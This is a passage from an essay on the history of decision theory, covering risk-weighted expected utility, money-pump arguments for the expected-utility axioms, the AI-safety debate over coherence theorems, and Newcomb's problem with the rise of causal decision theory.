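Buchak lets each person decide how much an improvement counts when it is less than certain. A risk function r turns the chance of getting at least a certain outcome into a weight. For outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the risk-weighted expected utility is

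u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last and pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the man should take the stable job. The man who squared his chances of winning €60 and €100, and so violated independence, was following this rule.

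The rule also permits Allais's choices. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.9901, while Gamble 3 is worth 0.0121 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.02. A cautious person gives ticket 1 a lot of weight in Gamble 2, where it is the only ticket that pays nothing, but less in Gamble 4, where it is one of 90 losing tickets.

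Buchak proved that anyone who obeys a set of axioms strictly weaker than those for expected utility maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, with a unique probability function and a unique risk function. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is rational but denies that rationality requires it.

Defenders of the sure-thing principle answer, as Savage did, that only one ticket wins, so the others should not matter. Buchak holds that a person chooses a gamble as a whole, and that people with the same utilities and probabilities may reasonably differ over how much the worst cases count. Savage and Allais had the same disagreement, but Buchak states exactly how the other tickets may matter.

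In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees with Buchak about which preferences are rational but rejects her account of how beliefs and desires should combine to produce them. Expected utility theory can permit the same preferences if the risk a person ran is counted as part of the outcome. But this defence redescribes the outcomes, so it needs a limit on how they can be redescribed, as Savage's argument to Samuelson did.

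Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, find expected utility theory too restrictive but also reject Buchak's alternative. They defend an axiom called betweenness, which implies that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is just as good. Buchak's theory violates this axiom when, for example, the risk function is r(p) = p². A certain 4 and an even chance of 16 or nothing are then both worth 4, but a coin toss between them is worth only 3.

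### Koopmans and the standing of Savage's system

Economists took up Savage's theory quickly, with some help from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, a history of the episode, draws on a 1961 letter from Savage to de Finetti. Savage recalled that during a lecture at the Cowles Commission early in 1949, he had the idea of deriving probabilities the way von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities. Koopmans, the Commission's director, called a seminar on the idea for the next morning. Savage resented this because he had not yet had a chance to work on it. Koopmans thought Savage neglected his own good ideas, and made him promise to report on this one at a meeting in Boulder that summer.

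Koopmans kept promoting the theory after Savage published it. At a 1955 conference in Pittsburgh, he criticized the prominence given to the English economist George Shackle, who measured uncertainty by potential surprise instead of probability, and asked for more attention to Savage's axioms. In a 1957 book, he presented Savage's system as his main example of what axioms could do for economics, and wrote that its postulates "seem unobjectionable".

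This is good evidence that Koopmans helped to spread the theory, but not that the theorem converted him, since he was enthusiastic five years before Savage published the proof. The economist Kenneth Arrow also welcomed Savage's approach in a survey written in 1950, largely because of what Savage had said in person. Both men already wanted a mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, and Savage supplied one. *Uncertainty goes mainstream* describes the archival evidence as scattered, and Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, offers no definitive answer to how, when and why economists came to accept this picture of rationality.

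The theorem did affect which theories they took seriously. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the act whose worst outcome is best, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed weighing the worst outcome against the best. Critics found both rules arbitrary because no axioms of rational behavior supported them. Ellsberg's formula had the same weakness. Gilboa and Schmeidler later avoided it by giving axioms for a rule similar to Wald's. But axioms alone were not enough. Shackle had offered some for his theory, and economists still set it aside.

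Theorems also made disagreements more precise. Baumol and Samuelson had argued about whether utility was measurable and whether lotteries resembled baskets of goods. Later critics could accept most of Savage's axioms and reject the sure-thing principle, as Buchak does, so their opponents knew which axiom to defend. But the best-documented changes of mind from the 1950s came from thinking about that principle or its relatives, not from a theorem. Samuelson accepted independence because of an argument from dominance, and Savage changed his choice between Allais's gambles by thinking about lottery tickets. In his 1971 preface, Savage wrote that if he rewrote the first part of his book, he would supplement the postulates with less formal arguments, "each convincing in its own way".

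## Money pumps and the repair of a weak argument

The usual argument for transitivity is a story, which suits Savage's wish for less formal arguments. Suppes published it in 1955 with Donald Davidson and J. C. C. McKinsey, and they credited it to Norman Dalkey, who later violated Savage's axioms when Ellsberg gave him the urn problem.

### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story. A man has an offer of a university job, and three contracts lie on the dean's desk:

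| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The man prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. He holds A, and the dean charges $1 for each exchange ($20 in Gustafsson's version). The dean offers him C, then B, then A, and he pays each time. He now has the contract he started with and $3 less, and the dean can begin again.

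Such a series of trades is a money pump. It works only if the payments don't change the man's preferences, so that he still prefers C to A when C costs a dollar. That is a modest assumption, since someone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay some tiny amount for it. The usual conclusion is that circular preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and his co-authors were thinking of the lost money. They may have meant only that whichever contract the man picks from the three, he would rather have one of the others. Savage felt this kind of discomfort when he caught himself with circular preferences, and it did not depend on anyone exploiting him.

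### Reasoning back from the last offer

The man in the story treats every trade as if it were the last. Suppose he knows about all three offers in advance. The argument has to allow him this, because a swindler who knows more than his victim can exploit a perfectly rational person. The man can now use backward induction, also called sophisticated choice. He predicts what he would do at the last offer, uses the prediction to decide about the one before it, and so on back to the start:

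1. At the third offer he would hold B and could pay a dollar for A. He prefers A to B, so he would accept.
2. At the second offer he would hold C. If he paid for B, he would go on to pay for A, and end up with A and $3 less. If he refused, he would keep C and have lost only $1. He prefers C to A, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer he holds A. If he pays for C, he will stop there. He prefers C to A even at a cost of $1, so he accepts.

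He pays once, stops, and has a contract he prefers to his original one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), explains why longer pumps of this design also fail. Someone who correctly predicts their own choices makes the first trade only if they prefer its eventual outcome to what they already have.

The American philosopher Frederic Schick had made the point informally in 1986. He argued that a man who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders", and can refuse to pay for any more deals. Schick also questioned the assumption that a series of trades is worth the sum of what each is worth alone. The man might pay $1 for any one of the three exchanges but refuse to pay $3 for all of them, because together they would leave him with what he started with.

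The same objection applies to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 60% likely and dry weather is also 60% likely. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. But she can work this out and refuse the second ticket once she has the first. She then avoids the guaranteed loss, though her two probabilities still add up to 120%, which looks like a mistake whether or not anyone sells her a ticket.

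### An exploiter who comes back

By the 1990s many philosophers agreed with Schick that foresight stops the pump. Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund, had argued this himself in a 1995 article. In the autumn of 1997, while thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel, he found a pump that foresight does not stop.

In the older pump, a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz's exploiter is persistent. There are three rounds, and if the man refuses an exchange, the dean offers the same one again in the next round. The result depends only on how many exchanges he makes:

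| Exchanges made | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C, and $1 less |
| Two | B, and $2 less |
| Three | A, and $3 less |

The man prefers each result to the one above it, but he prefers the top one to the bottom one. He will therefore trade in the last round, whatever he has done before. In the middle round he knows this, so he knows that trading will lead to one more exchange in total than refusing. He prefers one more, so he trades. In the first round, trading will lead to three exchanges and refusing will lead to two. He prefers A with $3 less to B with $2 less, so he trades every time, even though he foresees the loss and could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

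Rabinowicz had denied that someone with foresight could be exploited in this way, but he now said that they could. He had also doubted in 1995 that exploitation would prove anyone irrational, and the new pump did not remove that doubt. Sobel, who had maintained in 1997 that certain cyclical preferences can be reasonable, reached a similar conclusion about the two pumps in *Money Pumps* (2001). He found that a well-informed man with such preferences is safe from the first pump but is ruined by Rabinowicz's.

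Rabinowicz named the earlier article, the argument and the date, which is unusually good evidence that the argument changed his mind. Like Nicolaus Bernoulli, he found the troublesome example himself. The claim's precision also helped, since anyone can check a three-round decision by working through it.

There was still a gap. When the man considers refusing in the opening round, he assumes that he would choose rationally afterwards. But by his own reasoning the refusal would be a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may expect to make others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed the gap with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The man again starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

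1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B at no charge.
3. Exchange A for C at no charge.

If he reached the offer of C, he would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. This means that refusing to pay the dollar would leave him with B. He prefers A with a dollar less to B, so he pays the dollar to keep A, which he already had.

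This time the reasoning does not depend on what he would do after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the offer of C without having made one. He would then be thinking clearly and would take C, but that would make his refusal of B a mistake. So he cannot reach the offer of C without a mistake. Now suppose he could reach the offer of B without one. He would have to take B, but that would make his refusal to pay the dollar a mistake, so he has to pay. Gustafsson adds that if the man's preferences are firm enough to survive small changes in price, a longer series of offers can cost him more than $1 million.

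### Keeping to a plan

Backward induction now causes the loss it once prevented, so one response is to give it up. In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice. A resolute person looks at everything they could end up with, picks a plan that leads to an acceptable result, and carries it out. If the man in the dean's office resolved to refuse all three offers, he would leave with A and his dollar.

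A person with cyclic preferences first has to choose a plan, which is awkward when, for every result, there is another he prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if the person has no defensible choice from the whole set of options, and benign if he has one. McClennen assumed that a defensible choice always exists.

The man then has to refuse C when the dean offers it, although he prefers it to A. Gustafsson finds six accounts of how he might do this and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument. If the man simply acts against his preference, he is irrational, because his preference is supposed to cover everything he cares about. If making the plan changes his preferences, so that he no longer wants C, he escapes by giving up his cyclic preferences, which a defender of the argument can welcome. If making the plan leaves him unable to take C, he has an option that the original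 problem did not include, and the dean could charge him for it.

The man might also care about keeping to his plans or avoiding the money pump. Gustafsson replies that by the time the dean offers C, the reasons for the plan are gone, and what the man could have had earlier is a sunk cost. This reply relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which only the options still open can affect which choice is rational. Ellsberg's answer to Pratt violated this principle, because Ellsberg let a bet he could no longer win affect the value of the one he held.

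Rabinowicz defends resolute people against the charge that they have changed the problem, because they still face each choice as it comes and could depart from the plan. But he denies that reason requires resoluteness, which he compares to self-control, an ability people have in different degrees and can train. A person who can't rely on their later self should take that into account, and is not irrational for lacking that ability.

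### What each axiom's pump assumes

Gustafsson offers a defense of all the axioms of expected utility theory. Besides decision-tree separability, the arguments share the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for nothing. They also need the premise that if your preferences would force you to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational now, however unlikely that situation is. The other premises vary:

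| Axiom | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Completeness | If two options are incomparable, a small enough cost added to either leaves them so. You should not risk a loss when nothing better could come of it. |
| Transitivity | Completeness, and either that a small cost breaks a tie or that a gamble is better if it does at least as well in every event and better in some |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity, and that a lottery gets worse if one of its prizes does |
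| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, independence, and that you should not pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the chances |

The arguments in the table build on one another, so a successful attack on completeness would damage all but two of them. The exceptions are the money pump against cyclic preferences and the argument for a weak form of independence, which do not need completeness.

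For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump. Suppose a woman likes two candy bars better than one but would accept no risk of sudden death to get the second. If she had two bars and some risk of death, she would pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, however small it was. She gets a little safety for her money, so her loss is not certain, and many people would not think her foolish.

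### Sure losses and independence

A man who squares his chances of winning when he values a gamble shows how a money pump for independence works. He prefers €60 to a ticket with a 70% chance of €100. But if a coin toss will pay him €100 on tails, he would rather get the ticket on heads than €60 on heads. Suppose he holds the gamble that gives him the ticket on heads and €100 on tails, which is worth €72.25 to him.

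A dealer tells him that if the coin lands heads, she will offer him €60 for the ticket. He knows he would accept, because the ticket would then be worth only €49 to him. So if he waits, he will get €60 on heads and €100 on tails, a gamble he values at €70. Before the toss, the dealer offers to go away for €1. He pays, because his original gamble minus €1 is worth €71.25 to him. If he had refused both offers, he would have kept the original gamble without paying anything.

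Buchak's theory permits his preferences, so anyone who accepts the argument has to reject that theory. In a related money pump for Ellsberg's urn, Pratt's dollar becomes a loss. Suppose a coin toss gives a woman Bet III on heads and Bet II on tails. After the toss, she would pay a dollar to exchange Bet III for Bet IV, or Bet II for Bet I. Before the toss, she can see that these exchanges would leave her with the same even chance of winning and a dollar less, so she would pay 50 cents to avoid the offers. Ellsberg had already heard the main step of this argument from Pratt, and it did not change his mind.

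In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from a stronger assumption than Gustafsson's. Hammond assumed that you should follow a plan if and only if you would choose its result in a single choice among the results of all available plans. Gustafsson assumes only that you should not pay for what you could keep for free.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma objected in 2020 that arguments like Hammond's combine two ideas of what a person's aims are. Backward induction makes sense if his aims at any moment are his preferences at that moment, while judging whole plans from the start makes sense if his aims are fixed by what he preferred at the start among the results then open to him. When the coin lands heads, the man with the ticket should sell it under the first idea and keep it under the second.

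Gustafsson replies that someone who cannot meet two sensible standards at once is irrational, and that people who maximize expected utility never face this conflict. The reply works only if both standards apply to the man. If only his initial preferences matter, his mistake is selling the ticket, and he needs more self-control rather than different preferences.

Mark Machina, the economist who had modeled choice without independence, attacked separability with an example. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin lands in Abigail's favor, and the mother now prefers to give it to Abigail. Machina took this to show that what might have happened can rationally matter. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given after a fair toss is a different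 outcome from one given without a toss.

Savage's argument to Samuelson needed a limit on such redescriptions, and Gustafsson supplies one. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. This rule allows the mother to care about fairness, and he argues that it does not allow anyone to care about having been pumped. But the dispute is then about what a rational person may care about, which is what Allais and Savage had disagreed about.

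Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988), also used sequences of choices to defend independence, arguing that people who give it up become inconsistent over time. If the theory has to be relaxed, he would rather give up completeness, the requirement that preferences rank all options. Gustafsson agrees with him about independence but not about completeness.

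### Options that a person cannot compare

Suppose a man owns a violin and is offered a painting. He prefers neither, but he is not indifferent between them. If he were, taking even a dollar or two off the value of one would make him prefer the other, and it does not. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

The simplest pump has two exchanges. A man swaps his violin for a dealer's painting, then pays a dollar to swap the painting back for the violin. He has no preference against either exchange, yet together they leave him with the same violin and a dollar less. But he can refuse the second exchange and keep the painting, which leaves the dealer with a violin she may not want.

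In a 2016 article, Gustafsson held that the second exchange is permissible but makes the first one irrational, and that the first would have been fine if the man had kept the painting. He withdrew this view in the 2022 book because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens later. He now holds that the first exchange is irrational whatever the man does next, because it exposes him to a loss and cannot give him anything he prefers to the violin.

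This principle of precaution leads to a pump that forces the man to pay. The dealer makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Keep the violin and pay $1.
2. Keep the violin and pay $2.
3. Take the painting for nothing.
4. Take the painting and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, he might accept or refuse, because he can't compare the violin with the painting minus a dollar. At the third, refusing could lead him to pay for the painting and could not lead to anything he prefers to getting it free, so he would accept. At the second, he is choosing between the violin minus $2 and the free painting, which he can't compare, so he might pay. At the first, refusing could therefore cost him $2 and could not bring him anything he prefers to the violin minus $1. He pays the dollar, although he could have kept the violin for nothing by refusing every offer.

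### The dispute over coherence theorems

AI safety researchers have argued about the same pump because they want to know whether a very capable machine would have to maximize expected utility. Much of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong, whose list *Coherence Arguments* includes essays from both sides. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that avoids defeating its own aims will look like one that maximizes expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and a co-author replied that no theorem shows this.

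Thornley's main point is that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish only which preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They contain no claims about exploitation or any other kind of loss. Showing that violating the axioms leads to a loss requires a money pump argument, which depends on premises that an agent can reject.

Thornley proposed a policy that blocks the money pump for completeness: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Suppose the man with the violin follows it. If he refuses to pay $1 to keep the violin, he will not later pay $2. If he refuses the free painting, he will not later pay a dollar for it. So he can refuse the first offer and still end up with the violin or the painting and all his money. He never has to act against a preference, because he only uses the policy to choose between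 options he does not rank.

The same policy would protect the man with the three contracts, but it would require him to choose against his preference. After refusing B, he must also refuse C, because he prefers B to C. He is then left with A, although he prefers C to A. The policy is therefore a much better defense of incomplete preferences than of cyclic ones.

Gustafsson had considered a similar rule, that you keep to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He granted that if rationality required people to follow this rule, his argument for completeness would fail. But he could not see what would be irrational about breaking it. By the time the dealer offers the painting for a dollar, the man can no longer get it for free, and Gustafsson saw no reason why his earlier refusal should matter.

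This is a fair question about what reason requires of a person, but it matters less if we want to know what will happen to a machine. Someone could build a machine that always follows the policy and can predict that it will, and nobody could pump it with these offers, whether or not it would be irrational.

Some of Thornley's critics thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behavior, we can describe it as having a certain kind of consistency. On this reading the word "theorem" is still justified, but what counts as self-defeating is partly a matter of judgment, which has to be defended for each axiom.

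Others said that Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong theorems, and pointed to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, under certain conditions, if no other rule beats a given rule for acting on evidence, that rule maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. This is closer to what he needs, because it starts from rules that do badly. But it measures how badly they do with a single number for each outcome, which assumes that the agent can compare all outcomes, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts completeness.

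A more practical reply is that an agent that must refuse options because of what it turned down long ago has to remember everything it turned down, and may miss trades it would otherwise make. How much this matters depends on how often such choices come up. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a small result, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

### A danger or a conflict

Gustafsson intends a money pump to show that something is wrong with the preferences even if nobody ever exploits them, so the rarity of dishonest deans does not weaken the argument. For the same reason, a person who drops one of the preferences to avoid losing money has made the change the argument supports, not refuted it.

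Rabinowicz thinks this is more than the pump can show. Suppose a couple own a flat in Rome, and each can trade it without the other's consent. The wife prefers Oslo to Rome and Rome to Paris, while the husband prefers Paris to Oslo. The wife pays an agent to exchange Rome for Oslo, the husband then pays to exchange Oslo for Paris, and the wife pays to exchange Paris for Rome. They own the Rome flat again and have less money, although neither has cyclic preferences. The couple lack a way of deciding together, but neither is irrational. Rabinowicz suggests that one person at different times can be in a similar position.

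Gustafsson answers a similar defense by the philosopher Brian Hedden. The couple lose money because they want different things, but the man in the dean's office wants the same things throughout and knows exactly what he has done so far. His earlier and later selves should therefore have no trouble cooperating, and if they still lose money, the obvious explanation is their preferences. This seems right for cyclic preferences, since the man's earlier and later selves don't disagree.

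Rabinowicz's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that we judge an attitude by the reasons for it as well as by its effects. Someone comparing jobs on rank, salary and location might prefer whichever is better on two of the three, a sensible method that can produce cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz compares this person to someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting something true. She has good reason to distrust her future opinion, and nobody would tell her to trust it, even though a bookmaker can use her distrust to arrange a series of bets on which she is certain to lose money. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), Rabinowicz still denied that such arguments show that the constraints they support are rational in themselves. His opponent there, Isaac Levi, accepted arguments from bets offered all at once but rejected every argument from bets spread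 over time. The question of whether being exploitable shows that someone is irrational also arises about schemes that philosophers have built to exploit causal decision theorists.

Cyclic preferences conflict even without a bookmaker. If the dean let the man choose freely among all three contracts, he would prefer another contract to whichever one he chose. The sensible method of comparing two jobs at a time wouldn't settle the choice, so he would need a further rule. The money pump shows that his preferences can also make him lose something he values. Incomplete preferences, by contrast, don't rule out any of the options. A conflict appears only when we add the principle of precaution and forbid the man to consider what he has turned down.

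This difference may explain who changed their minds. Rabinowicz and Sobel came to accept that a person with foresight and cyclic preferences can be exploited, and a worked example was enough to show it. Rabinowicz did not accept that such a person is irrational, and no decision tree could show that without a further premise about rationality. Gustafsson's change of mind about completeness was smaller. In both works he held that swapping the violin for the painting is irrational if the man then pays to swap back. He changed his mind only about whether the swap is irrational when the man keeps the painting.

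## Newcomb's problem and the rise of causal decision theory

Those who argued over axioms and money pumps assumed that everyone knew how to calculate an option's expected utility. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem in which two ways of calculating it give opposite answers. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, had invented the problem, and Nozick heard it from a mutual friend in 1963. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick's article set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

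### One box or two

In Nozick's version, the predictor is a being that, as far as you know, has never been wrong. You can take a closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both that box and another containing $1,000 (two-boxing). The being put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take that box alone. It left the box empty if it expected you to take both, or to leave the choice to something like a coin toss.

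| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the being has predicted, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the being is right again, one-boxers will get $999,000 more than two-boxers.

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was, with each half thinking the other was just being silly (quoted in Spencer's book review, *Newcomb's Problem*). Newcomb would have taken only the closed box. Benford (2010), a physicist who wrote several papers with Newcomb, remembers his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

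### The evidential and causal calculations

Evidential decision theory, in the form Richard Jeffrey gave it in 1965, tells you to weight each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the states S. Let utility equal dollars, and suppose the being is right with probability p whichever choice you make. Then

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

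V(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the being's accuracy, p, is greater than 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing. If the being is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the open box held $500,000 instead, the being would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

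Causal decision theory ignores what your choice merely indicates. The being has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. So you should use the same probability q that the million is there for both acts:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probability q that the million is in the box, so the being's accuracy makes no difference.

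Evidential and causal theorists can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice. An evidential theorist does not have to believe that taking only the closed box causes money to be in it, and a causal theorist can be nearly certain that she will find that box empty.

### Dominance and the choice of states

Since two-boxing does better in both columns of Nozick's table, dominance seems to recommend it. But someone could divide up the possibilities by whether the being was right:

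| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four outcomes are the same, but now neither act dominates the other.

Dominance applies only if the states do not depend on the choice, and each table meets this condition in a different sense. In Nozick's table, the states are whether the million is there, and your choice is strong evidence about this but has no influence on it. In the other table, the states are whether the prediction was correct. Your choice is no evidence about this if the being is equally good at predicting both choices, but it does have an influence, because the being has already made the prediction and you can still make it true or false. If only causal independence matters, we should use Nozick's table, where taking two boxes dominates. If only probabilistic independence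 matters, we should use the other table, where neither choice dominates.

This was awkward for Savage's theory, which gives each state one probability regardless of the act. With Nozick's table and any fixed probability for the million, Savage's formula favors two-boxing. With the other table and a 90% probability that the prediction is correct, it gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. So the theory supports either answer until someone explains which states to use. Nozick complained in 1969 that Savage recommended dominance without restriction and seemed to have left himself no way to say where it applies. Nozick made a similar complaint about Jeffrey, who thought it a virtue of his own theory that it did not mention causes or influence.

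Nozick proposed following dominance whenever the acts do not influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. He was not satisfied with his discussion, and hoped that publishing the problem would bring a solution and let him stop thinking about it. According to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, he returned to it in 1974 and in 1993, by which time he wanted to give some weight to both ways of reasoning.

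### From a verdict to a theory

After Nozick's proposal, two-boxers could defend their choice by citing dominance. But that choice conflicted with Jeffrey's rule, the standard one for maximizing expected utility when acts and states are correlated, which required taking one box.

Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher who had worked on the logic of "if", suggested a way out in a letter of May 21, 1972 to another philosopher, David Lewis. The letter appeared in print years later as Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*. He proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional:

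U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(S).

Here S is a possible outcome of act A, and A > S means "if I did A, S would happen". He argued that what matters in deliberation is comparing what will happen if you do one thing with what would happen if you did another. An act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to bring it about, but "only an ostrich" would treat that as a reason for the act. Someone who acted for that reason would be changing the evidence while knowing that this leaves the facts as they are.

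Stalnaker applied the formula to Nozick's puzzle, which he had just discovered. He accepted that you should bet against having won the million if you took both boxes, and bet on having won it if you took only one. But he didn't think this gave someone who took both boxes a reason to wish they had taken only one, because that choice would have changed only the fair odds for the bet.

The letter shows how the theory began, but it does not record a change of mind. Stalnaker wrote that his "intuitive reaction" was to choose the dominating act, and that this seemed to conflict with maximizing expected utility. His new formula removed the conflict, so he could keep both the verdict he already held and the principle he did not want to give up.

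Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the idea into a full theory. They presented a short version at a congress in Canada in 1975, circulated a longer draft in January 1976, and published it in 1978 as "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". One kind of expected utility uses Jeffrey's conditional probabilities, and the other uses the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to do this, that would happen".

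The recommendation then depends on how we read those statements. Suppose you are about to take both boxes. You might think, "If I were to take only one, the being would have predicted that, so the million would be there." If this thought is true, the second kind of expected utility favors one-boxing too. Gibbard and Harper needed a reading on which it is false even if the being never makes a mistake. On that reading, you hold the past fixed and imagine changing only your choice.

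*Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether ordinary English works this way. It seems true, for example, that if a man who insists on eight hours' sleep had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed earlier. The inference runs backward, from when he got up to when he went to bed. The paper does not press the point, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want. But stipulating a reading can't show that it should guide a choice. To show that, they still needed the judgment that you should take both boxes, or some other argument.

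Howard Sobel, Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon produced versions of their own. Skyrms began by separating the factors within a person's control from those outside it. Lewis used what he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things you care about depend, or don't depend, on what you do now. Both versions fit a common pattern:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K),

where each K is one such hypothesis, or one arrangement of the factors you can't control, and V(A, K) is how good the act would be if K were true. Since K covers everything your act does not influence, its probability stays the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, that the million is there whatever you do and that it is absent whatever you do, so the calculation is the earlier one with q.

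This pattern handles chance better. Stalnaker's formula seems to require a fact about how a coin would have landed if you had tossed it, and many philosophers doubt that there is one. In Lewis's approach, it is enough for K to specify that the coin would have had an even chance of landing heads.

Armendt, who worked on foundations for causal decision theory, found the four versions "in spirit very much alike", though he thought their differences were philosophically significant. Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), also treated them as one idea with different emphases. He called Jeffrey's theory simple, elegant and powerful, and objected only that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" in Newcomb problems. He granted that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about which choice was rational.

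By the early 1980s, two-boxers had a theory to set against Jeffrey's. Younger writers also began to treat the correctness of two-boxing as a premise. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, starts from the belief that dominance gives the right answer and concludes that the problem is a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. The new theory could reassure two-boxers that their choice was consistent with maximizing expected utility, much as the models of the 1980s reassured people who shared Ellsberg's preferences. But one-boxers could still reject the premise that two-boxing is correct, and admire the new theory as an exact account of the two-boxers' mistake.

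### The smoking gene

Medical examples were harder for one-boxers to answer, because they keep the structure of the problem but leave out the predictor. Nozick's 1969 article included one in which a man must choose between an academic career, which he slightly prefers, and life as a professional athlete. He may have inherited a fatal disease from his father, together with a tendency to choose the academic life. Choosing to become an athlete would be evidence that he had not inherited the disease, but it would not affect whether he had.

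The best-known example comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that a gene might explain why smokers get cancer more often. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but suppose that Fisher had been right, that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that smoking is harmless. A woman would enjoy smoking a little:

| | Has the gene | Does not have the gene |
|---|---|---|
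| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −100 | 0 |

If 80% of smokers have the gene and 20% of non-smokers do, her evidential calculation gives 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79 for smoking and 0.2 × (−100) = −20 for not smoking. On this calculation, it seems she should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a gene she already has or lacks. On the causal calculation, smoking is better by 1, whatever the probability of the gene. Many people who would leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem find the evidential advice absurd in the smoking case.

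Stalnaker's letter contains a more realistic version. A man thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene explains the whole correlation. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and that his choice would tell him nothing about which explanation is right. Evidential decision theory uses the full difference in risk, 15 percentage points. Causal decision theory uses the increase he should expect smoking to cause, which is 7.5 points, the average of 15 if smoking causes cancer and zero if the gene does. If he would accept up to a 10-point increase in risk for the pleasure of smoking, he should smoke under the causal theory but not under the evidential one. Stalnaker thought it clear that the causal figure was the relevant one. The example also makes the causal theory seem useful beyond cases with strange predictors, since people often have to guess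 how much of a correlation is causal.

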